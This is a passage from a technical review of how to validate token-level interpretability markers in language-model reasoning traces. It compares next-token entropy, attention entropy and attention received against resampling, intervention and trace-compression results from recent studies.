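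A low correlation between a marker and a resampling measure doesn't show which is at fault. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people first accepted the thermometer because its readings agreed with how hot things felt, but it proved more consistent than touch, fitted physical laws better, and eventually became the standard. A marker could likewise turn out better than a noisy resampling measure. Showing this would require the marker to predict something else, such as the results of a larger set of rollouts.

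Cronbach and Meehl also advise against concluding that a test simply "is valid". They suggest estimating upper and lower bounds on how much of the test reflects the attribute. Squaring the correlation of 0.30 gives a tentative lower bound of 9% for the share of the shift score's variance that reflects influence. The score's squared correlation with next-token entropy is 38%. If influence and indecision are separate attributes, that 38% must reflect something other than influence, so the upper bound is 62%.

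### 7. Repeat on other models, tasks and hard cases

Interpretability results often change when researchers repeat the analysis. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) took four samples of 1,000 examples each from the same set of about 10,000 and confirmed that a standard method finds noticeably different circuits in each sample. It measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number that appear in either set. The index can also compare sets of selected tokens. If two layers each select 1,500 tokens and have 1,000 in common, the index is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5.

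*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates instability caused by the data sample from instability caused by the choice of method. More data can fix only the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends repeating an analysis with several random seeds, different settings and paraphrased inputs, and reporting the fragile findings along with the stable ones. When Li and colleagues trained a model on only the 20% of tokens with the highest attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed, while the other three beat ordinary training by 6.5 points on the hardest benchmark. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the method fails or that it improves on ordinary training.

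The team repeats its analysis with two other models and finds gains of 0.004 and −0.001. It also needs hard cases, because surprisal passed every test based on averages but failed to account for most of the difficulty of garden-path sentences. The team collects 40 traces in which an ordinary-looking token, such as a first name or an opening parenthesis, determines the answer. Three of the 40 decisive tokens have shift scores in the top 5%, compared with two expected by chance.

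### 8. Intervene

The reference measure already involves an intervention, but so far the team has only correlated the shift score with its results. The team can also change how much a token matters and check whether the score changes accordingly. Cronbach and Meehl considered such experiments more powerful than measuring the same subjects again after uncontrolled experience.

Suppose a trace contains the words "The current year is 2024". The year can decide the answer to "Who is the British head of state?" but is irrelevant to "What is the capital of Britain?" The team writes 200 pairs of this kind, with the same sentence at the same position in both versions, and confirms by resampling that the year matters in only one. Because token type and position are the same within each pair, no regression is needed to control for them. In 108 of the 200 pairs (54%), the shift score is higher in the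 version where the year matters. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 61%, so this could easily be chance.

The team can also replace tokens with high shift scores, one at a time, and let the model continue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a necessity score for parts of a network as 1 minus the ratio of performance after the replacement to normal performance, and the same score works for tokens. If accuracy falls from 80% to 68%, necessity is 1 − 0.68/0.80 = 0.15. If replacing tokens of the same type at similar positions, but with lower shift scores, reduces accuracy to 70%, necessity is 0.125, so most of the damage comes from replacing that type of token at that point in the trace, regardless of its shift score.

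Such an effect doesn't show what the token does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes showing that a component matters from showing what role it plays. It describes experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanently damaging it impaired singing only briefly. The sudden silencing had also disturbed regions downstream. Later components in a language model can likewise partly make up for an attention head that researchers remove. A large effect may therefore include damage elsewhere, and a small one may only mean that the model recovered. To claim that high shift scores mark changes of plan, the team would have to predict which later sentences should change after a replacement and which should stay the same.

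### Do standards made for people suit networks?

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a personality test to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate their tests on a particular human population, and the scores may not mean the same thing outside it. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) adds that standard validation methods depend on meaningful differences between individuals, and it is unclear what the equivalent is in a language model.

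These are strong objections to using human questionnaires on models, but they apply much less to the eight steps. The steps borrow psychology's rules of evidence but none of its test items or norms. They also compare tokens, and a single trace contains hundreds or thousands. Influence on the outcome is a change in the probability of an answer, which researchers can estimate without assuming the model has a mind. Sühr and colleagues themselves want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI and validate them by the general principles of measurement.

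Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives a philosophical version of this reply. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a concept gets its meaning from a network of testable relations to other concepts and observations. Researchers can therefore study "reasoning" in a model without first proving that it exists as an inner trait. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that stronger claims should require more evidence. A team that claims only that the shift score helps find influential tokens can rely on held-out gain and comparisons with nulls. If the team claims that the model "hesitates" at those tokens, it must also show that the model has a process resembling hesitation.

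The objection still partly applies to terms borrowed from the study of people, such as "processing difficulty", because a model can't slow down at a hard token as a reader can. Psychology doesn't always meet its own standard either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

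## Testing next-token entropy

Most of the evidence for next-token entropy comes from model training, where selecting tokens by entropy works well. When researchers have used entropy to decide which parts of a finished trace a model doesn't need, it has mostly done no better than random selection.

### Sampling and training at high-entropy tokens

Wang and colleagues called the 20% of tokens with entropy above 0.672 "forking tokens" because they expected the reasoning to branch there. To test this, they sampled forking tokens at one temperature and all other tokens at another, and measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Lowering the temperature for forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it moderately for forking tokens improved accuracy, while raising it for the others could make the model write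 nonsense.

Part of this result follows from how temperature works. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, halving the temperature raises the 0.999 to 0.999999, which changes about one draw in a thousand. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, they become 0.69 and 0.31. Lowering the temperature therefore does little at low-entropy tokens, whether or not they matter. Many of them seem to matter, because the text turns into nonsense when a high temperature makes the model get them wrong. The experiment is a good reason to sample more freely where the model is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the answer depends mainly on those tokens.

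Wang and colleagues then used entropy to choose which tokens a model learns from. They used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many solutions, a program marks them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of correct solutions more probable and those of incorrect solutions less probable. The algorithm normally uses every token, and they compared this with using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch.

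| Model size (parameters) | Six-benchmark average, all tokens | Six-benchmark average, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| 14 billion | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| 32 billion | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse when it learned only from the other 80%. The largest model also improved more on programming problems when it trained on the high-entropy tokens, although its training problems were mostly mathematical. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, since the largest model's average response grew from 5,849 to 7,227 tokens. All three models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family. A Llama model also scored higher with the method, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues find this result less convincing.

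A model can evidently learn as much from the high-entropy fifth of the tokens as from the whole text, or more. The other tokens may still have a large influence on the answer. When the algorithm reinforces a token w, it raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p(w), which is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and only 0.001 for one with a probability of 0.999. A correct intermediate result can therefore be essential to the solution but contribute almost nothing to training, because the model would have written it anyway.

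Wang and colleagues compared the top 20% of tokens by entropy with the top 10%, the top 50%, the bottom 80% and all tokens. A random 20% would have been a harder test, because in Li and colleagues' experiment a random 20% did nearly as well as all tokens.

### Combining entropy with a second signal

Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, came closer to that comparison. Their method trains on every token but gives some more weight than others. It multiplies entropy by the distance between the current model's prediction and that of a fixed reference model:

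score = (1 − Σ √(p(w) r(w))) × H(p)/log V

Here p is the current model's distribution, r is the reference model's and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. Zhang and colleagues added entropy to filter out confident mistakes. In one trace, the model wrote that 37 is divisible by 4. The distance there was 0.77, but the entropy was only 3% of its maximum, so the score was close to zero.

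They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of weights and tested it on AIME 2024. Equal weights and random weights both gave 36%. Entropy alone gave 39%, distance alone 40%, extra weight for the top 20% by entropy 41%, and the combined score 43%. Entropy therefore helps, and uneven weighting alone does not explain the gain. The order of the better methods is less certain, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

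Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the score finds the tokens that matter, which is closer to what interpretability researchers need. They took 500 successful traces with 412,000 tokens and labeled the pivotal ones in two ways:

- A language model with about 72 billion parameters marked substitutions, deductions and divisions into cases.
- The researchers masked or resampled each token eight times and had the solution worked out again. A token was pivotal if this flipped the outcome.

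When tokens were ranked by entropy and distance combined, 72% of the top tenth were pivotal, compared with 55% when they were ranked by distance alone and 15% when they were chosen at random. Adding entropy to distance clearly helps. There is no figure for entropy alone, so we can't tell how well it would do without distance.

The labels are doubtful. Du and colleagues found that language models are poor at picking out influential steps. Eight resamples are also very few. If the model would still succeed 90% of the time after a replacement, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight fails, so many harmless tokens would count as pivotal if one failure were enough. The published figures are also not quite consistent. If 15% of all tokens were pivotal, a top tenth that is 72% pivotal would contain only 48% of the pivotal tokens, but Zhang and colleagues report 69%.

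In their most striking result, disturbing the 5% of tokens with the highest combined scores lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points, while disturbing a random 5% lowered it by 3.2. But random tokens are a weak control because they differ from the selected ones in type and position. Resampling would make the control weaker still, because tokens with almost no entropy, about half of those in Wang and colleagues' data, usually come back unchanged. A fairer control would force the same number of tokens to change, using tokens of the same type at similar positions.

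### Deleting sentences by entropy

If entropy shows where the important reasoning is, a model should be able to answer using only the text selected by entropy. Researchers trying to shorten traces disagreed about which text to keep. Zeju Li and co-authors reported that they could remove up to 80% of the lowest-entropy steps without losing accuracy, while Chen Huang and co-authors improved accuracy by removing high-entropy tokens. Few studies had compared either method with random deletion.

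Candussio, Scalena and colleagues made that comparison with six models from three families in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They kept between 1% and 90% of each trace, put the shortened version back into the model's reasoning section and made the model answer immediately. They divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy with the full trace and averaged this ratio over the range of lengths. The table gives the average for randomly chosen sentences, then the difference from keeping the sentences with the lowest or highest mean entropy instead. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

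| Model | AIME 2025, random | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy | ZebraLogic, random | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.930 | −0.001 | −0.080 | 0.950 | −0.045 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.932 | +0.011 | −0.064 | 0.951 | −0.043 | −0.001 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.777 | −0.001 | −0.082 | 0.936 | −0.016 | −0.018 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.914 | −0.124 | −0.056 | 0.973 | −0.022 | −0.013 |
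| gpt-oss-20b | 0.872 | −0.129 | −0.060 | 0.876 | −0.026 | −0.052 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.832 | −0.023 | −0.082 | 0.888 | +0.016 | −0.027 |

Across all 36 combinations of model and question set, keeping high-entropy or low-entropy sentences never beat keeping random ones by more than about 0.03, and keeping low-entropy sentences did worse by as much as 0.14. On AIME 2025, keeping high-entropy sentences did worse than keeping random ones for every model.

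Averaging entropy over a sentence could hide a single important token. If one token has an entropy of 2 and the other 19 are near zero, the average is only about 0.1. Candussio and colleagues therefore repeated the test with individual tokens.

### Numerals and restored activations

With single tokens, low entropy seemed to help in mathematics. On three years of AIME problems, random tokens preserved on average about half of Qwen3-4B's full accuracy, while the lowest-entropy tokens preserved 82% to 87%. Three other models showed a similar advantage, but the two gpt-oss models did not. On the logic puzzles, Qwen3-4B did slightly worse with low-entropy tokens than with random ones.

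Candussio and colleagues trace the advantage to numerals, which tend to have low entropy in mathematical traces. They attribute this to the small number of digits the model can choose from, but ten equally likely digits would still have an entropy of 2.3 nats, so the earlier text must also usually determine the digit. Because numerals record the results of calculations, keeping low-entropy tokens keeps many of those results.

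To separate the two properties, they tried keeping only numerals, and then only low-entropy tokens other than numerals. On the AIME problems, both usually did much worse than random selection. The model received either bare digits or symbols and function words without numbers, and neither was much use to it.

They then kept the same few tokens but used activation patching to restore the activations the model had computed at those positions when it had the full trace. The table shows how much of a trace the models needed to keep 90% of their full accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models.

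| Tokens kept | Text alone | Activations restored |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | full trace | 9% |
| Lowest entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Lowest entropy without numerals | full trace | 70% |
| Highest entropy | 93% | 78% |

Numerals now did best, and low-entropy tokens without numerals did far worse than random tokens. This is strong evidence that the apparent benefit of low entropy in mathematics comes from the numerals. On graduate-level science questions with restored activations, low-entropy tokens scored within 0.01 of random tokens for all six models.

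Candussio and colleagues conclude that the information needed for the answer is spread along the whole trace and that simple rules can't pick out a few tokens that contain it. Their results support this for entropy, but less clearly for mathematics in general, where the simple rule of keeping the numerals was enough with only 9% of the tokens. As with any activation patching, the model may also have copied the information from earlier positions, which could explain why even a random third of the tokens was enough.

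### Splitting entropy into three choices

Next-token entropy combines uncertainty about whether the next token will be a connective or content with uncertainty about which connective or which piece of content it will be. For example, the next token could be a connective such as "Wait" or content such as "12", and there are several possible tokens of each kind. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) separates these uncertainties by dividing the vocabulary into scaffold and content. The scaffold contains 71 connectives and similar words, along with punctuation and formatting, and everything else counts as content.

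Let s be the total probability of the scaffold tokens. The probability of any one of them is s times its probability within the scaffold, so its surprisal is the surprisal of writing scaffold at all plus the surprisal of that particular token. The same holds for content tokens with 1 − s. Averaging over the vocabulary gives an exact identity:

H(p) = H(s) + s × H(scaffold) + (1 − s) × H(content)

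H(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token will be scaffold. H(scaffold) and H(content) are the entropies within each part after rescaling its probabilities to sum to 1.

Papamichalis and Ruane illustrate the problem with two invented positions. The first is at the boundary between two thoughts, where the model may or may not write a connective but the content that follows is almost determined. The second is in the middle of a calculation, where a connective is unlikely and the content is uncertain. The values are in nats.

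| Quantity | Boundary | Mid-calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of scaffold, s | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Whether to write scaffold, H(s) | 0.693 | 0.098 |
| Which scaffold token, s × H(scaffold) | 0.805 | 0.033 |
| Which content, (1 − s) × H(content) | 0.042 | 1.316 |
| Next-token entropy, H(p) | 1.540 | 1.447 |
| Content entropy, H(content) | 0.083 | 1.343 |

Next-token entropy is highest at the boundary. But uncertainty about content is 16 times greater in the middle of the calculation than at the boundary, equivalent to a choice among nearly four equally likely tokens. A researcher who used next-token entropy to find where the model's content is determined would therefore inspect the wrong position.

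How often this matters depends on the model. Papamichalis and Ruane measured the share of the highest-entropy 20% of tokens where the scaffold terms, H(s) and s × H(scaffold), outweighed the content term. The share was 0% to 3% in the older models GPT-2 and Pythia, 19% to 24% in general Qwen2.5 models, and 26% to 41% in models trained on mathematics or on the traces of a stronger reasoning model. When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote its own traces, about a third of the high-entropy tokens were scaffold tokens. Connectives rank high on Wang and colleagues' list of words with the highest average entropy, but most high-entropy positions contain something else, so the list can give the wrong impression.

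These shares depend heavily on the word list. When Papamichalis and Ruane added function words such as articles and prepositions to the scaffold, the share for one Pythia model rose from 0.4% to 28.9%.

The scaffold also matters, because the choice of connective can determine the answer. Suppose a model writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability, and each word always leads to a different answer. The content entropy is then zero after either word, even though the connective determined the answer. To see whether connectives have any such effect in practice, Papamichalis and Ruane swapped them in the reasoning model's traces and compared the first content token that followed. Knowing the connective reduced the uncertainty about that token by 0.81 nats. Connectives therefore affect the next few words, but this experiment doesn't show how often they change the final answer.

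### Removing restated answers

Papamichalis and Ruane also tested whether content entropy is better than ordinary entropy for shortening traces. They kept the highest-scoring tokens, gave them back to the model and asked for the answer. Content scores did much better at first, but so did keeping the end of the trace, which made them suspicious of the result. Models often state the answer in a sentence before writing it in its final form, so a model given the end of a trace may only have to copy it.

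They repeated the test after deleting every occurrence of the correct answer and the last sentence of each trace. The table shows the percentage of grade-school mathematics problems the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answered correctly when given half of each trace. These scores use surprisal, but entropy gave results within a point of them.

| Text kept | Original traces | Answers removed |
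|---|---|---|
| Highest surprisal | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Highest surprisal, content only | 52.0 | 12.0 |
| Random scattered tokens | 38.7 | 12.4 |
| Random contiguous block | 61.6 | 40.5 |
| Last half | 75.1 | 39.1 |
| Whole trace | 75.5 | 41.2 |

Without the restated answers, the content score did no better than randomly scattered tokens. It still beat both ordinary surprisal and randomly scattered tokens when the model received three quarters of the trace. But no token score beat a random contiguous block in any of the five combinations of model, question set and length that Papamichalis and Ruane tried. A block is easier to read than isolated tokens, so these tests partly measure whether the text still makes sense.

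The deletion method is crude because it removes useful parts of the last step and misses answers that the model phrased differently. The fall from 75.5% to 41.2% for whole traces is therefore only a rough estimate of how much the model had copied. Papamichalis and Ruane point out that none of the earlier compression studies they cite, including Candussio and colleagues' study, removed restated answers. Some of the numerals that worked so well in that study may have been the answer itself.

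### Divergence from a uniform distribution

Another apparent marker is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's prediction and a uniform distribution u, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, 1/V. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, write it out as a measure of how much information a prediction contains. It is entropy in another form:

KL(p‖u) = Σ p(w) log(V × p(w)) = log V + Σ p(w) log p(w) = log V − H(p)

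In the head-of-state example, the distribution over the three years has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and log₂ 3 is 1.585 bits, so the divergence is 0.085 bits. Since V is the same at every position, divergence and entropy have a correlation of −1 in any data, and ranking tokens by one gives the reverse of ranking them by the other. A study that tests both is therefore testing a single marker, and agreement between the two results is not extra evidence for either.

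The equality holds only for this formula. Swapping p and u, or using Jensen-Shannon divergence, can give different scores to two predictions with the same entropy. Feng and colleagues select tokens by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each prediction and the average prediction over the whole response. They chose it because two predictions with equal entropy may favor entirely different tokens.

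They trained three models with up to 7 billion parameters on the 10% of tokens that scored highest. On average, the rate at which at least one of four attempts solved a problem was 4.37% better than with ordinary training and 4.98% better than with training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Selecting by entropy was therefore slightly worse than using all tokens in these small models. This roughly agrees with Wang and colleagues, who found large gains only above 8 billion parameters.

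### Where the model decides

The results for training and for shortening traces seem to conflict because they concern different properties. A model learns most where it could easily have written something else, but to answer from a shortened trace, it needs the results it has already worked out. In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, the plan to convert to decimal was the turning point. After converting, the model can answer without rereading the plan, but it still needs the numbers. Candussio and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason not to shorten traces by entropy, but only weak evidence against the idea that decisions happen at high-entropy tokens.

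That idea has had the least direct testing. *TIDE* offers the best support, but its evidence relies on a combined score, an easy comparison and doubtful labels. None of the experiments above measured how much entropy alone improves predictions of changes in the final answer over a baseline of simple text properties.

Entropy will miss some decisions because a model sometimes draws an unlikely token where entropy is low. If a token with a probability of 0.05 changes the answer and the only alternative has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.20 nats, far below Wang and colleagues' threshold, but surprisal would flag the token because it is high, at 4.3 bits.

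False alarms are a bigger problem. A trace of 4,208 tokens has about 840 in its top fifth by entropy, but at the rate found in Du and colleagues' smallest model, it would contain only about three influential steps. Even if all three began with a high-entropy token, more than 99% of the high-entropy tokens would not begin an influential step. At best, a researcher using entropy would have to resample a fifth as many positions.

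## Testing attention entropy and attention received

Next-token entropy describes a model's output, while attention weights describe an earlier stage of its computation. Researchers derive two markers from these weights. Attention entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention, and attention received measures how much attention later tokens give it.

### Two markers from one set of weights

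Let a(t, j) be the weight that a head at token t gives to token j. Then:

attention entropy of token t = −Σ a(t, j) log₂ a(t, j), summing over every visible token j

attention received by token j = (1/m) Σ a(t, j), summing over the m tokens t that come after j

In this invented example, each row shows how one token divides its attention.

| | The | year | is | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | | | |
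| year | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |
| is | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | |
| 2024 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Attention entropy is computed from a row of the attention matrix, and attention received from a column. The token "2024" has the highest entropy, 2 bits, but receives no attention because no token follows it yet. The token "year" has an entropy of 1 bit but receives the most attention, an average of 0.375 from the two later tokens.

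### Choices behind the formulas

The 48-layer model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 1,920 attention heads, so each formula gives 1,920 values per token. Researchers have to choose among these values or combine them. In *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, Oh and Schuler (2022) used only the last layer because it feeds most directly into the prediction. Li and colleagues used a middle layer for most of their analyses.

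Averaging across heads before calculating entropy can also give a different result from averaging afterwards. Suppose one head gives all its weight to "The" and another gives all its weight to "year". Each has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 0. Averaging the weights first gives an even split between the two tokens, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The difference between the two results is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the heads. Oh and Schuler calculated entropy for each head before combining the results. Li and colleagues averaged the weights first, so their measure also rises when the heads' weights differ.

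We must also choose how to treat the first token when measuring entropy. Models often give a large weight to a special token at the start of the text. A head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each visible token, and the start token contributes very little because its value vector is close to zero. If the start token has a weight of 0.9 and four other tokens have 0.025 each, the entropy is 0.67 bits. If we multiply each weight by the length of its token's value vector and rescale the results to sum to 1, the start token's weight falls to almost zero. The other four then have equal weights, assuming their vectors are equally long, and the entropy is about 2 bits.

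This problem is part of a wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's behavior. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that it doesn't, because very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that a trained model might never produce those alternative weights, and that one explanation can be good even if others exist. In 2020, Goro Kobayashi and co-authors proposed the correction for value vectors, arguing that weights alone leave out the value vectors, which also determine each token's contribution. However this dispute ends, a marker can be useful if it predicts the results of interventions.

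### How attention entropy depends on length

Attention entropy can rise along a trace just because the text is getting longer. With N visible tokens, its maximum is log₂ N, which a head reaches when it gives every token the same weight. The maximum is 6.64 bits for 100 tokens and 9.97 bits for 1,000.

The normalized version divides by this maximum:

normalized attention entropy = H / log₂ N

Some researchers instead measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attention weights and uniform attention u, which gives each visible token a weight of 1/N. As with next-token entropy, this is the same quantity in another form:

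KL(a‖u) = log₂ N − H

Unlike the vocabulary size in the earlier case, which is fixed, N increases with every token. So divergence and entropy can behave differently across positions, even though they carry the same information at any single position.

| Attention pattern | Visible tokens | Entropy | Normalized entropy | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all tokens | 100 | 6.64 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
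| Even over all tokens | 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Even over 10 tokens | 100 | 3.32 bits | 0.50 | 3.32 bits |
| Even over 10 tokens | 1,000 | 3.32 bits | 0.33 | 6.64 bits |

The last two rows show that normalization doesn't remove every effect of position. A head that always attends to ten tokens has constant raw entropy, but its normalized entropy falls as the text grows and its divergence from uniform attention rises. Li and colleagues found that switching from raw to normalized entropy can reverse a conclusion. Tokens with diffuse attention drew on more distant text than tokens with concentrated attention when measured by raw entropy, but on slightly nearer text when measured by normalized entropy.

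### Attention entropy and reading times

Oh and Schuler's work is the most directly linked to reading research. They built on a proposal by Soo Hyun Ryu and Richard Lewis, who compared attention to the way readers retrieve earlier words from memory. In "the key to the cabinets is", a reader has to connect "is" with "key", and "cabinets" may interfere. If a model's attention is similarly divided among several candidates, high attention entropy might predict slow reading.

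Oh and Schuler used self-paced reading times from 181 people reading ten English stories, and go-past times from ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. They fitted their regressions to half of each dataset, used a quarter to choose the best predictors and kept the last quarter for the final test. The baseline contained word length, position in the sentence, word frequency and surprisal from the smallest GPT-2.

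They tested normalized attention entropy, corrected for value vectors, and the shift in attention from one token to the next, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in attention weights. The table shows how many milliseconds an increase of one standard deviation in each measure adds to reading time.

| Data | Attention predictor | Its effect | Effect of surprisal in the same regression |
|---|---|---|---|
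| Stories, self-paced | Entropy | 6.87 ms | 2.56 ms |
| Stories, self-paced | Shift | 6.59 ms | 2.82 ms |
| Newspapers, eye tracking | Entropy | no usable estimate | 4.22 ms |
| Newspapers, eye tracking | Shift | 1.05 ms | 3.81 ms |

On the stories, attention entropy had a significant effect beyond that of surprisal, and the effect was more than twice as large as surprisal's. On the newspapers, the estimated effect had the wrong sign. Oh and Schuler attribute this to poor convergence (the fitting procedure probably failed to settle on a good solution) and count the result as nonsignificant.

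This failed replication is weak evidence that the effect is zero, because a regression that hasn't converged doesn't give a reliable estimate of an effect's size. But it leaves the success on the stories without independent support. Oh and Schuler suggest that self-paced reading and eye movements may reflect different processes, but the datasets also differ in their texts and readers. A fitting problem seems at least as likely, since entropy and shift correlated at 0.91 on the newspapers and shift had a significant effect there, though only about a sixth as large as on the stories.

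They added up the attention scores of the tokens in each word that GPT-2 splits, as researchers do with surprisals, but there is no similar justification for adding normalized entropies. A word made of two tokens that each score 0.6 gets 1.2, so the predictor partly reflects the number of tokens. Long and rare words are the most likely to be split, and controlling for length and frequency may not fully remove this effect.

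### Attention entropy in training and error detection

Li and colleagues tested whether tokens with high and low attention entropy contribute differently to reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different subsets of the tokens and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 34.4 when trained on every token and 33.7 when trained on a random fifth. It did worse than with random selection when trained on the fifth of tokens with the lowest attention entropy, scoring 31.7, and worse still with the highest fifth, scoring 22.1 because most of those runs collapsed.

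Li and colleagues got better results when they kept all the tokens and changed the tokens' weights during training. Emphasizing low-entropy tokens first and high-entropy tokens later raised the average to 37.2. They think the low-entropy tokens stabilize the early stages, but the reverse order did nearly as well, at 36.9. They did not compare either schedule with random weights that changed over time, so some of the gain could come from weighting tokens unevenly, regardless of entropy.

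To control for position, they trained on only the first or last fifth of each response. Training on the first fifth almost completely failed, and the last fifth did worse than all tokens. So attention entropy does more than select the beginning or end of a response, but a block of consecutive tokens is a crude comparison for a marker that selects scattered ones. They describe random selections matched for token type and position, which would be a much better test, but report no results for them.

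Token type could matter a good deal. Words such as "divide" and "minus" tended to have high attention entropy but low next-token entropy, while "Wait" and "Maybe" tended to have the opposite. Across 97,995 tokens, the two entropies correlated at only −0.19. This is good evidence that they are separate markers, but not that either one finds important tokens. Li and colleagues warn against using attention entropy as an importance score.

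van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, tested whether attention predicts that an answer is wrong. For each head, van Dijk averaged the divergence from uniform attention over the tokens of the answer, then trained a logistic regression on the averages from all heads. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5. Across three models, it was 0.89 to 0.91 on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, about 0.84 on trivia, 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that combine several facts, and 0.77 to 0.95 on grade-school mathematics.

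These results are well above chance, but they concern whole answers, and length may explain part of them. The divergence contains log N, which depends on how much text the model has seen. On the trivia questions, answer length had an AUROC of 0.36, which van Dijk treated as uninformative, but this becomes 0.64 if shorter answers count as more likely to be correct. A better test would put length in the regression first and measure what attention adds. Divergence over the prompt alone gave 0.77, so much of the signal may reflect the question rather than anything that happens as the model answers.

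van Dijk also reports that the signal is concentrated on factual words, because named entities made up 73% of the words with the most extreme divergence. The sample contained 1,445 words, so the top 1% is about 15 words, and 73% of those is 11. Named entities were already 961 of the 1,445 words, or 67%, so ten of the 15 would be expected by chance. The data therefore give almost no evidence that high divergence picks out this type of token.

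### Sentences that receive attention

Bogdan and colleagues tested attention received on their 20 mathematics traces. For each head, they calculated how much attention every sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They looked for "receiver heads", whose attention is concentrated on a few earlier sentences. They measured concentration by kurtosis, the average fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. In a trace of 100 sentences, kurtosis would be 98 for a head that gave all its attention to one sentence and 1 for a head that divided it evenly among 50.

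They report three correlations that answer different questions:

- A correlation of 0.67 between the heads' kurtosis on one half of the problems and on the other half shows that much the same heads concentrate their attention on different problems. This is split-half reliability for choosing heads, not for scoring sentences.
- The 16 most concentrated heads correlated with one another at an average of 0.60 in how much attention they gave each sentence. Randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, so most of the agreement is not specific to receiver heads. Position or wording could produce it.
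- A sentence's score from the top 64 heads correlated at 0.22 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.30) with its average effect on later sentences, measured by resampling.

The last figure is the most relevant to finding important steps. The correlation was positive in 18 of 20 traces, so the relationship is fairly consistent, and noise in the resampling scores limits how strong a correlation any marker could reach. But the correlation is with effects on the content of later sentences, not on the final answer. Self-checking sentences, for example, were among the types that received the most attention from receiver heads, yet they had relatively little counterfactual importance for the answer.

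Bogdan and colleagues also removed heads from the model. Accuracy on 32 problems was 64% with all heads in place. It fell to 28% without the 512 most concentrated heads, and to 37% without 512 others, mostly chosen at random from the same layers. The difference was smaller when they removed 256 heads, with accuracy at 49% without the most concentrated heads and 53% without the others. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but this doesn't show that the sentences they attend to are the important ones.

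Bogdan and colleagues concede that a sentence's position affects its score. Later tokens divide their attention among more text, which lowers the scores of late sentences. The effect can be large. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token trace spreads its attention evenly over the text so far. Token 100 then receives an average weight of 0.0026 from later tokens and token 900 receives 0.0011, purely because of their positions. If a researcher adds up the attention instead of averaging it, token 100 scores about 22 times as high as token 900.

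Heads also tend to give more weight to nearby text, which has the opposite effect, because every sentence that follows a late sentence is close to it. Bogdan and colleagues saw no sign that these effects invalidated their findings, but they corrected for them only by leaving out pairs of nearby sentences. They did not test whether the correlation of 0.22 remains after controlling for position and sentence type.

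### Predicting which tokens a model can lose

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) report a much higher correlation in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* They introduced greedy pruning, which shortens a finished reasoning trace one token at a time. At each step, the method tries deleting each remaining token in turn and calculates the probability the model assigns to the rest of the reasoning and the correct answer. It removes the token whose deletion leaves that probability highest, then repeats. The order of removal ranks the tokens from most to least dispensable.

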